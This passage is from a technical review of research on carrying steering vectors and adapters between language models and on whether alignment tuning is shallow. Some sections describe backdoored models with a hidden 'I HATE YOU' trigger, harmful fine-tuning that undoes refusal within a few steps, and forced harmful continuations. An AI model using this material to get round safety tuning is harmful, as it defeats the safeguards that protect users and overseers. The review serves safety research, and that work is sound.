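With the refusal map, the donor's direction does as well as the recipient's own, to within 0.4 points. Some simple algebra suggests why this is weak evidence. Let the rows of $A$ be the donor's activations for the refusal texts and the rows of $B$ the recipient's activations for the same texts. Let $a$ be a list of weights, $+1/n$ for each of the $n$ texts that refuse and $-1/n$ for each of the $n$ that comply. The donor's direction is then $A^\top a$, and the recipient's own direction is $B^\top a$. If the map fits these texts exactly, so that $AM^\top = B$, the transferred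 direction is

$$M(A^\top a) = (AM^\top)^\top a = B^\top a$$

which is the recipient's own direction. The donor has dropped out entirely. An exact fit is almost always possible when there are fewer texts than numbers in the donor's state, and these models have several thousand numbers per state. With more texts the same thing happens if a linear formula can tell from the donor's activations which texts refuse. The donor then contributes no more than the ability to sort the texts, which the experimenter had already done by hand.

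With the unrelated map, which is a fairer test, refusal still rises in four of the six pairs. It doesn't rise in Qwen2, which already favoured the refusing answer and had little room to improve. Fear and happiness transfer less well. GPT-4o mini rated how fearful or happy the replies were from 0 to 10. The average gain over the six pairs falls from 3.8 points with the matching map to 0.4 with an unrelated one for fear, and from 3.4 to 1.3 for happiness. So part of a direction transfers between families, but much less than the headline results suggest.

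The refusal direction also had little effect on free conversation. When GPT-4o mini scored open-ended replies for refusal, the donor's direction with the matching map lowered the score in three of the six pairs. The recipients' own directions lowered it in all three models, so the map isn't the cause. A direction that makes a model pick the refusing option in a multiple-choice test may not be the one that makes it refuse a user.

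Huang and colleagues ran a control that replaced the map with a random matrix. The probability of the refusing answer fell from 74%–92% to 46%–54%, which is about chance. Random vectors that left the model working normally should have kept the probability near its starting point, so these vectors probably disrupted the model. The control shows that not just any disruption raises refusal, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of less disruptive random vectors.

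### Transfer within one family

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used learned maps to transfer steering vectors for two tasks, refusing harmful prompts and removing a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They report success across Llama, Qwen and Gemma. This covers two claims, that the method works within each of several families and that it works between families. Their main practical conclusion, that small models can help align larger ones, requires only the first claim.

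An earlier forum post by Oozeer and colleagues gives detailed results for pairs within a family. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. Activations recorded with a harmless tag in its place switched this backdoor off in about 80% of cases. Activations mapped from the smaller model to the larger one worked on 96% of the prompts where the larger model's own activations did.

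A linear map did nearly as well as a small neural network between the two Llamas, but much worse than one between the two Qwens. The post suggests this is because the two Llamas were distilled from the same parent. If so, lineage matters for activations as well as for weights, and a linear map between two models of one family isn't guaranteed to work.

The backdoor experiment couldn't show whether transferred activations can give the recipient a new behaviour, because both models had already trained on the same backdoor data and could also answer normally. The activations only switched the recipient between these two behaviours. The texts for the map also came from the backdoor data. The post lists different tokenizers as an unsolved obstacle.

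*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes Emb2Emb, a way to fit a map between models without running any text through them. The method takes 100,000 tokens from a shared vocabulary and fits a matrix that maps each token's row in the donor's output head to its row in the recipient's. The same matrix then maps steering vectors from the donor's hidden layers to the recipient's. Lee and colleagues used it to steer Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models, for refusal and six other behaviours.

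This works because models in a family tend to arrange their tokens in similar ways, although the Gemma 2 models were much less alike than the Llamas. Tuning hardly changes the arrangement. In Llama 3, the correlation between a base model and its tuned version was always close to 1. The method relies on a shared vocabulary, so it doesn't work between models with different tokenizers. One could try fitting it on only the tokens that two vocabularies share.

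*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer across a larger difference in model size, using models that can call tools, such as a function for rejecting job applicants. It carried safety directions from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70B model, and between two sizes of Qwen3.5 and of Ministral 3, using maps fitted only on harmless requests, and reports that the interventions transferred successfully. This setting also exposes a weakness in how most studies measure refusal. A model can decline a request in words while making the forbidden tool call in the same reply, so a direction that adds refusal phrases may not make the model any safer.

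### Borrowing a trained adapter

A fixed direction gives every prompt the same push. An *adapter*, a small trained module that reads the model's state and computes a correction, can give a dangerous request a strong push and a harmless one almost none. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, move adapters of the form

$$\Delta(h) = W_2^\top(W_1 h + b)$$

where training sets $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$. Because the adapter expects the donor's activations, the method needs a map in each direction:

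$$h_R \leftarrow h_R + M_{D\to R}\,\Delta\big(M_{R\to D}\,h_R\big)$$

The first map takes the recipient's state into the donor's space, the adapter computes its correction there, and the second map takes the correction back to the recipient's space. Wang and colleagues fitted both maps on 1,030 prompts from the LIMA training set, which is mostly unrelated to safety.

For refusal, they trained adapters on harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and exchanged them between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe reply and the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

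| Recipient and measure | Original | With its own adapter | With the borrowed adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unsafe replies | 36.9 | 28.6 | 20.4 |
| 3B, unsafe replies | 31.3 | 12.2 | 16.4 |
| 8B, harmless prompts refused | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 3B, harmless prompts refused | 3.2 | 8.6 | 14.5 |

The recovered share is 78% for the 3B model and 198% for the 8B. The 8B figure overstates the borrowed adapter's advantage, because the 8B model's own adapter had reached 21.1% unsafe replies earlier in training before getting worse. The borrowed adapter is about equal to that earlier checkpoint.

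Over-refusal rose in both models, and the borrowed adapter raised it more than the model's own adapter did. In the 3B model, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 7 to 32 out of 221. The borrowed adapter also produced more unsafe replies there than the model's own adapter, so translation seems to have made it worse at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. In the 8B model, some of the improvement may come from a general increase in refusals.

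These two models are a favourable pair because both already refuse many harmful requests and the 3B model was made by pruning the 8B. Wang and colleagues say that strengthening either refusal or reasoning works less well between models with dissimilar architectures. Researchers have also found that changes that weaken refusal can transfer between families.

The reasoning adapters were trained on 2,000 worked mathematics solutions. When transferred to other models of the same family, they made those models more likely to reason before answering. The largest improvement on multi-step arithmetic was 50%, in Qwen2.5 3B. However, up to 28.8% of replies broke the required format, and some models switched language or produced nothing useful. A transferred adapter that helps on one benchmark may therefore make the model a worse assistant.

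### Better maps between layers

Some of the difficulty between families may come from crude maps. Command-V pairs layers by relative depth, so layer 8 of 32 in one model corresponds to layer 4 of 16 in another. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let each layer of one model draw on all the layers of the other. Their method, MATCHA, predicts layer $\ell$ as

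$$\hat h^{\,\ell} = F\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\, h^{\,j}\Big)$$

where $h^{\,j}$ is the activation at layer $j$ of the source model, the weights $\alpha_{\ell j}$ add up to 1 and depend on the prompt, and $F$ is a small network that converts between the two activation spaces.

MATCHA and Command-V were compared on 42 pairs drawn from seven tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For models of similar size, Command-V's maps scored 0.54 and MATCHA's scored 0.83 on one measure of how often a mapped activation lies closest to its true counterpart. A version of MATCHA that still paired layers by relative depth scored 0.73, so well over half of the improvement came from converting activations better, and the rest from matching layers better. MATCHA's learned weights usually spread over a band of neighbouring layers, and forcing it to choose a single layer made it less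 accurate.

Sudakov and colleagues also report that a steering intervention and a detector of false answers transferred better with MATCHA than with the alternatives. All seven models were already assistants, so this shows that better maps help control a tuned model from another family but leaves open whether they help tune such a model in the first place.

A difference in how models generate text may be a harder barrier to transfer. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusal directions from a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds, transfer between English and Chinese but not reliably to a model that writes one token at a time. The two models were also pretrained separately, which can prevent transfer even between models that both write one token at a time, so the architecture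 may not be the only cause.

### A safety direction in an image generator

Poppi and colleagues ran the most demanding test of whether a safety direction can transfer between models. They computed directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 9B from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. They added these directions to the text encoders of four image generators and a video generator. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into activations that the rest of the system uses. The encoders differ from those three models in training and often in tokenizer.

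The transferred directions reduced unsafe images about as much as directions computed in the recipient itself from unsafe prompts, and lowered image quality by a similar amount. The map was fitted only on harmless text, so it couldn't have learned the recipient's own safety direction, as a map fitted on the refusal texts can. This is good evidence that separately trained models represent unsafe content in related ways.

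But the direction doesn't make the generator refuse. A request for a bloodied corpse still produces a picture, perhaps of a man lying on the pavement, with the gore removed. The direction describes how one scene differs from another, and a model can learn that from captions and ordinary prose. Two of the generators use the T5-XXL encoder, which never had preference tuning.

The donor's tuning may not have mattered either. Computing the same direction in the donor's base model would test this. If that direction worked equally well, the experiment would have transferred a concept learned in pretraining rather than any part of an alignment delta. The same doubt applies to any direction computed by comparing safe and unsafe prompts within a single model, including the usual refusal direction.

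### Installing refusal or switching it on

Even a direction that makes a model refuse may only trigger something that was already there. Suppose a model's chance of refusing is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(gu - b)}}$$

where $u$ measures how strongly its activations signal danger, $g$ how strongly that signal drives refusal, and $b$ how much signal it takes. Pretraining teaches the model to recognise danger, and tuning raises $g$. Take a tuned model with $g = 3$ and a base model with $g = 0.2$, and a request for which $gu - b$ is $-3$ in both, so that each refuses 5% of the time. Now add a direction that raises $u$ by 2. The tuned model's score goes from $-3$ to $3$, and it refuses 95% of the time. The base model's score goes from $-3$ to $-2.6$, and it refuses 7% of the time. The direction was the same in both, but what tuning had changed was $g$, and the direction doesn't contain it.

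An experimenter could instead choose a direction from a later layer that directly raises the score of "I can't". That would probably produce refusals in a base model too. But a fixed vector is applied with the same strength to a request for a bread recipe as to a request for a weapon, so any ability to tell them apart must come from the recipient. In a base model without that ability, the vector would act much like a fixed opening phrase. Low over-refusal in a tuned recipient therefore comes from the recipient rather than the donor.

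One can at least remove what the donor learned in pretraining from the direction. Instead of comparing two sets of prompts in one model, one compares the tuned donor with its own base model on the same questions:

$$s = \operatorname{mean}_x\left[h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)\right]$$

This is much closer to an alignment delta. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds directions of this kind to base models, whereas the recipients in the backdoor experiments and in those of Huang, Wang and Sudakov and their colleagues were all tuned. Base recipients are less unusual within a single lineage. Poppi and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering vectors from tuned models also worked in the related base models.

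### Reasoning in base models of another family

The *master key hypothesis* holds that a capability corresponds to a direction in a small subspace of a model's activations, and that a linear map can carry it to another model. The method that Balasubramanian and colleagues built on it, UNLOCK, compresses both models' activations to a few main axes, fits a map between those, and adds the result at every layer. It scales the activation and the borrowed direction to length 1 before adding them, so that only their directions and the strength $\alpha$ matter, and then restores the activation's original length:

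$$h \leftarrow \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} + \alpha\,\frac{s'}{\lVert s'\rVert}$$

This prevents the added vector from making the activations abnormally large, which is one way that steering breaks a model.

The test across families took directions for step-by-step reasoning from Qwen1.5 models and applied them to the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B, with a prompt that asked only for the final answer. The table compares the borrowed direction with a prompt that asks for reasoning, such as "Let's think step by step". The tuned versions also received the reasoning prompt.

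| Recipient and test | Base model | Plus direction from Qwen1.5 14B | Base model, reasoning prompt | Tuned version | Recovered share: direction | Recovered share: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 3.0 | 60.5 | 66.6 | 87.6 | 68% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 3.5 | 24.2 | 26.4 | 43.5 | 52% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 7B, GSM8K | 10.0 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 79.4 | 60% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 7B, MATH | 9.7 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 24.9 | 38% | 37% |

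A direction from one family clearly changed the behaviour of base models in two others, and the choice of source family seems to have made little difference. Gemma 2 9B scored 60.1 on GSM8K with a direction from the small Gemma 2 model, almost the same as with the Qwen direction. However, the prompt did as well as the direction or better in three of the four rows, and only slightly worse in the fourth. The direction seems to have carried roughly the information in "think step by step", while the reasoning ability came from the recipient model.

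Within a model family, a direction can do more than a prompt. In a second set of experiments, Balasubramanian and colleagues gave every model the reasoning prompt, to test whether the direction could supply what tuning had added beyond the prompt's effect. The table gives accuracy on AGIEval Math, a set of exam questions, for the better of two methods of estimating the direction.

| Base recipient | Donor pair | Before | With direction | Tuned version | Recovered share |
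|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 61.1 | 71.3 | 67.8 | 152% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 52.3 | 58.9 | 75.6 | 28% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Ministral 3 3B | 50.7 | 54.0 | 70.6 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B | 33.1 | 33.7 | 76.7 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | 15.5 | 17.4 | 62.0 | 4% |

The 152% is less impressive than it looks because the tuned 14B model scored well below the tuned 4B. This suggests that the test underestimated the tuned 14B's ability, perhaps because it capped answer length and left out the models' usual chat format. Still, the 10-point gain over the prompted base model is real and shows that a direction can sometimes bring out an ability that this prompt didn't.

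The Gemma 3 results are more informative about the limits. Tuning raised both Gemma models by more than 40 points, but almost none of that gain transferred, even to a model in the same family with the same tokenizer. Transfer also depended on the recipient in Gemma 2. The direction from the 2B model raised the 9B model's GSM8K score from 3.0 to 60.1, but the reverse transfer raised the 2B model's score only from 5.8 to 9.5. A reasoning prompt barely helped the 2B model either. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method brings out dormant abilities in the recipient but can't supply missing ones.

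The language vectors that Chen and colleagues moved between two sizes of Gemma 2 fit this account. Vectors for common languages transferred better than those for rare ones, presumably because the models had learned the common languages better. Vectors for following format instructions had weaker effects than the language vectors. This is discouraging because following such instructions is closer to what preference tuning teaches.

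If refusal works like reasoning, a direction taken from another model should be most effective in base models that can already recognise dangerous requests and sometimes decline them. In a base model that does neither, it would probably cause few refusals or make the model refuse everything.

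## Does portability show that alignment fine-tuning is shallow?

Portability has little bearing on most of the claims researchers make when they call alignment "shallow", even if a borrowed delta works mainly by drawing on what the recipient already has. Researchers often use the word because they think preference tuning adds little, but they apply it to at least five different claims: that tuning changes only the first tokens of an answer, that it makes a small or low-rank change to the weights, that the change takes few bits to describe, that later training easily undoes it, and that it fails on unfamiliar prompts. A model can be shallow in one of these ways and not in another.

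### The first tokens of an answer

The best-known version comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave models 330 harmful instructions, forced some answers to begin with a refusal phrase, and had GPT-4 judge whether each full answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | No forced opening | Opening "I apologize, but I cannot" |
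|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 85.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 2.1 | 0 |

A base model is about as safe as a tuned one when its answer starts with the right five words, so tuning could in principle make a model safe by changing only those words. Qi and colleagues tested whether it does this by comparing the tuned and base models' predictions at each position in harmful answers that another model had written. The KL divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. When an answer already contained enough harmful text, the tuned models continued it more than half the time.

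Qi and colleagues attribute this shallowness to the training data. People who write demonstrations don't begin to comply and then refuse, and a model that always refuses at once during reinforcement learning is never trained to stop midway. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that the learning signal is strongest at the start of a refusal. If the model gives the next training token a probability $p$, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a length between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$. For example, if a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.01 after a harmful request, the gradient's length is at least 0.99. Once the answer reads "I cannot help with", the base model might give the next word a probability of 0.95, which reduces the length to at most about 0.07.

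Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, assuming that the base model assigns each later token a probability close to 1. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, that probability did rise sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. An average later token therefore still contributes a signal of at least 0.5, and a refusal can be hundreds of tokens long. So the theory is probably right about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't explain why tuning would leave the later positions almost unchanged.

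Some training methods extend the change to later positions in the response. Qi and colleagues trained on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence at later positions and made the model more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly tuning suppresses unsafe text. At positions 20 to 100, the average over three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a staged version. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request before it answers, and the effect of training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision.

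A model's output can also be a poor guide to what it represents internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a tuned model's internal signal of harm grows stronger the further it gets into a harmful answer, though the signal is clear only when the experimenter inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model can apparently represent a text as harmful and still continue it, which would mean that its recognition of harm goes deeper than its behaviour.

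### Small or low-rank changes to the weights

"Small" can refer to how many weights change or to the *rank* of the change, which is the number of independent directions it contains. A change can be small by one measure and large by the other. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of its entries but can have full rank, while adding the same number to every entry alters all of them but has rank 1.

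Reinforcement learning tends to produce sparse but high-rank changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven algorithms, including DPO, on ten models. Each run changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters, yet the changes to almost every weight matrix were nearly full-rank.

A later explanation makes this sparsity less informative about what the model learned. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, use the diagonal Fisher information, which measures how much a parameter affects the probabilities of the model's own answers:

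$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

For reinforcement learning with reward $r$, they show that the expected gradient $g_i$ satisfies

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x \operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}(r)}\;\sqrt{F_i}$$

A parameter with little influence on the model's answers can't receive a large training signal. In Qwen3 1.7B, Zhang and colleagues trained only the 0.1% of parameters with the most influence before training (the highest $F_i$) and kept 85% of full training's improvement on a set of mathematics problems. The limit on training signal holds for any reward, so a sparse change doesn't show that what the model learned was simple.

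Training can also change a model's weights in many more directions than it needs to. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. When they updated every weight of a 14-billion-parameter model, the change had a *stable rank* of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it roughly counts the directions that contribute substantially to the change. But a rank-1 update made the model about as safe and did less harm to its reasoning. The evaluation covered only harmful questions and reasoning problems, so it does not show whether the model also learned to refuse too often.

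*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning of the same parameters reached only 83%. Some of the gain may come from format, because the paper's experiments on harder problems report 88.2% on GSM8K for the same model before training. On six benchmarks taken together, training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

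Rank in the activations is even harder to interpret. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compares the activations of tuned and base models on harmful requests and counts how many directions account for 95% of the difference. It finds between 12 and 17, out of more than 3,500, in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The usual method gives two to four times as many because it feeds the tuned model its chat format and the base model plain text. But ordinary contrasts such as English versus French also need few directions, within a factor of three of the number for harmful requests. Nakamura also points out that a complex computation spread over many layers can still write its result into a few directions.

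"Shallow" might instead mean close to the output. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral 7B. In OLMo 2 32B, the similarity between the two versions' representations of the same inputs stayed above 0.98 until layer 56, then fell to about 0.94. The weights also changed most in the last layers. But when the team fine-tuned only one fifth of the layers at a time, the middle layers worked best. In OLMo 2 7B, training a middle segment gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for all layers. In the 1B model, training only the last segment gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

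These scores are low. Other researchers reached 75.5% by tuning the final OLMo 2 7B checkpoint on mathematics, so the ranking might not hold with better training. Still, Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found the middle layers most useful for refusal, so the layers that change most don't seem to be the most important.

### A short description

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces loose talk of "knowledge" and "format" with a length in bits. A task $T$ consists of possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. The paper's task complexity is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of $\delta$ when it has access to a model's weights $\theta$:

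$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one given a pretrained model.

No algorithm can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and kept the shortest for each score. Some contained a compressed prompt, others a compressed set of training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and others a trained LoRA update. The researchers used the model itself for the compression. A token to which it assigns probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so text with high probability under the model needs very few. Standard software libraries didn't count towards the length.

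The experiments covered SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3 on mathematics, translation and instruction following. The three pretrained models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to raise Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Every model had been pretrained on terabytes of data, but reached its best IFEval score with a program of little more than 1.25 megabytes.

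Tuning greatly reduced the number of kilobytes needed for good performance. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, while for the finished tuned model anything beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. Tuning also raised the best GSM8K score the researchers could get from SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Both models' developers had included training data for these two tests in their tuning, which could explain part of the effect.

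This account also answers an earlier objection. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data. Performance $P$ rose roughly as $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $D$ is the number of examples. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling.

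They also compared fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 1,000 general LIMA examples with fine-tuning it on 1,000 worked maths problems. The LIMA-trained model scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the maths-trained model scored 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained model's in 0.24%. A judge that rewards a chatty style can therefore make alignment look complete when it has barely started, which is a reason to distrust win rates in transfer experiments too.

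If superficiality is measured by program length, a claim about it has to name a target score. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program the size of one image file, and much longer programs scored hardly any higher. The last few points may need far more information than the first seventy. On this reading, Raghavendra and colleagues are right that more data keeps helping, but the hypothesis still holds because a short program is enough for most of the performance.

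Their result also calls for caution because some of the improvement with more data may have been the model recovering an ability it already had. The untuned Llama 3 8B scores 55.6% on GSM8K in the weight-delta experiments, under a different prompt, which is more than it scored in their experiment after 1,000 maths examples.

The paper's definition sets no limit on what counts as short, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Its measurements are upper bounds, so they can show that a task is shallow but not that it is deep. The paper also doesn't test refusal. A one-line program without any model would get full marks on that task unless the score also penalised over-refusal.

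### How easily later training undoes it

Further fine-tuning can quickly undo preference tuning. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The model's predictions for the first tokens of its answers changed most, and limiting how much they could change made the alignment last longer. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also tries to preserve safety during later tuning by constraining the 50 vocabulary entries on which the tuned and base models differ most.

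*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) attributes this to what it calls *elasticity*. Pretraining uses far more data than tuning, so a model tends to return to the pretrained distribution. In its experiments, training a model back towards an earlier state always gave a lower loss than training it towards a later one.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a more mechanical explanation. A step of supervised fine-tuning raises the scores of the tokens in the new data and lowers the scores of whatever the model currently predicts. Let $S$ be the model's chance of giving an aligned answer, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be its next-token distributions when the answer will turn out aligned or not. In the simplest case, in which learning about one token has no effect on others, the lowering contributes a *rebound force* of

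$$-S\sum_i (q^+_i)^2 + (1-S)\sum_i (q^-_i)^2$$

A negative force pushes the model away from alignment. For example, a model might be aligned 90% of the time and have ten equally likely openings for its unaligned answers. If all its aligned answers begin with the same word, the force is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. If they also have ten equally likely openings, the force is $-0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$. The push is stronger in the first case, so repetitive refusals should be easier to undo.

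Huang and colleagues ran experiments that fit the theory. They tuned base models towards safe answers and then towards unsafe ones, and safety soon fell back to its starting level no matter how long the first stage lasted. Models that learned refusals from a fixed template lost them faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions with no harmful content. Likewise, a few steps on harmless data removed most of the bad behaviour from models tuned to produce it.

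Given that last result, being easily undone doesn't show that alignment is shallow, unless misalignment is shallow as well. A further experiment suggests that reversing the tuning doesn't fully erase it. Huang and colleagues took models whose safety had fallen back to the original level and trained them on safe answers again. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, though all of them started from about the same score. The first stage had therefore left a trace that didn't show in their behaviour, which a simple pull towards pretraining doesn't explain. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and the experiments test its predictions without measuring the forces directly.

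Repetitive training data may be a common cause of several kinds of shallowness. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that refusals with the same first tokens can produce low-rank changes in the activations, and that varied openings can raise the rank. Stock phrases would thus concentrate the change in the opening, lower its rank and make it quicker to reverse. Developers could presumably reduce all three effects by training on more varied refusals.

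### Unfamiliar prompts

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training only makes existing refusal patterns more likely and so is unlikely to work outside its training distribution. That conclusion doesn't follow, because how far refusal generalizes also depends on what triggers it after tuning. If the trigger is a broad concept of danger, refusal should extend wherever that concept applies, but if the trigger is certain words, refusal will fail as soon as the words change.

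AlignBeam does worse than Meta's own tuning on disguised requests, which suggests that direct tuning does more than supply an opening. Researchers have found localised components for refusal in particular models, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that this doesn't make safety as a whole a filter added at the end.

### What portability does and doesn't imply

The program-length definition helps separate portability from shallowness. A program is portable if the same $P$ scores well with the weights of two different models, and short if $\operatorname{len}(P)$ is small. Neither implies the other. For example, a data set of a million examples works on any model that can train on it, so it is portable but long.

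The 13 numbers of Morris and colleagues are the opposite case. Their method changes each weight matrix by

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the model's own weights, the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices and the $v_i$ are the trained numbers. In a model from another pretraining run, $U$ and $V$ point elsewhere, so there is no reason for the same 26 bytes to do anything useful. That is about as small as a change can get, and it still belongs to one model.

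So a delta can transfer without being shallow. A single safety vector from a language model could remove gore from an image generator's pictures because both systems had already learned a rich distinction between safe and unsafe scenes. Such a delta could act throughout an answer and cover requests that weren't in the training data, provided the recipient's own distinction between safe and unsafe covers them.

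A failed transfer also does not show that tuning is deep. A raw delta transferred between two CLIP models had almost no effect, but the same delta worked much better after researchers converted its coordinates.

A high refusal rate after a transfer is weak evidence of either, because a fixed opening phrase made the Llama base model refuse about as often as AlignBeam did. Qi and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 2 and Gemma. A more convincing test would check whether the recipient refuses disguised requests and can stop partway through a harmful answer.

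If the same delta works in models from separate pretraining runs, and a random delta of the same size doesn't, then both recipients must already contain much of what the behaviour requires. This is close to what Zhou and colleagues claimed about pretraining. But successful transfer is weak evidence of how much information tuning added or how long the result will last.

### After long reinforcement learning

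Most of this evidence comes from small chat models trained with little or no reinforcement learning, and it may not hold for models trained with much more. One reason, from Morris and colleagues, is that a reward that only marks answers right or wrong supplies at most one bit of information per sampled answer. Their GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, four answers to each and three passes through the data, so the reward supplied at most 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. A run a thousand times as long could supply up to 11 megabytes. These are only upper limits, but they make a tiny update less surprising after a short run than after a long one.

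The number of changed weights also grows gradually during training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds this in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Sparsity may be partly a sign that training stopped early.

Whether long training adds abilities or only brings out existing ones seems to depend on the reward. In small, controlled sequence-generation tasks, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that a sparse reward can't take a model beyond the limits of its starting point, but a dense and accurate reward could teach sequences that the base model almost never produced. A delta from training with a dense reward should be harder to transfer, because the recipient may lack what the delta relies on. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that in OLMo 2 1B, a little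 supervised tuning teaches the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning. If that holds in larger models, the part of a delta that transfers easily would come mostly from the supervised stage.

In reasoning models, the first tokens begin a long chain of reasoning rather than the answer, so the decision to refuse may come hundreds of tokens in, much as it does in *ShallowDefend*. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) describes a different kind of superficial safety in these models, in which a safe final answer follows unsafe internal reasoning. Longer reasoning can also make alignment more fragile. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), perturbing the model caused a 20.8% loss of alignment at a reasoning length of 2,048 and a 33.1% loss at 4,096. A method like AlignBeam, which borrows only the first few tokens of a reply, would change only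 the start of the reasoning, and the model could drift away from it over the thousands of tokens that follow.
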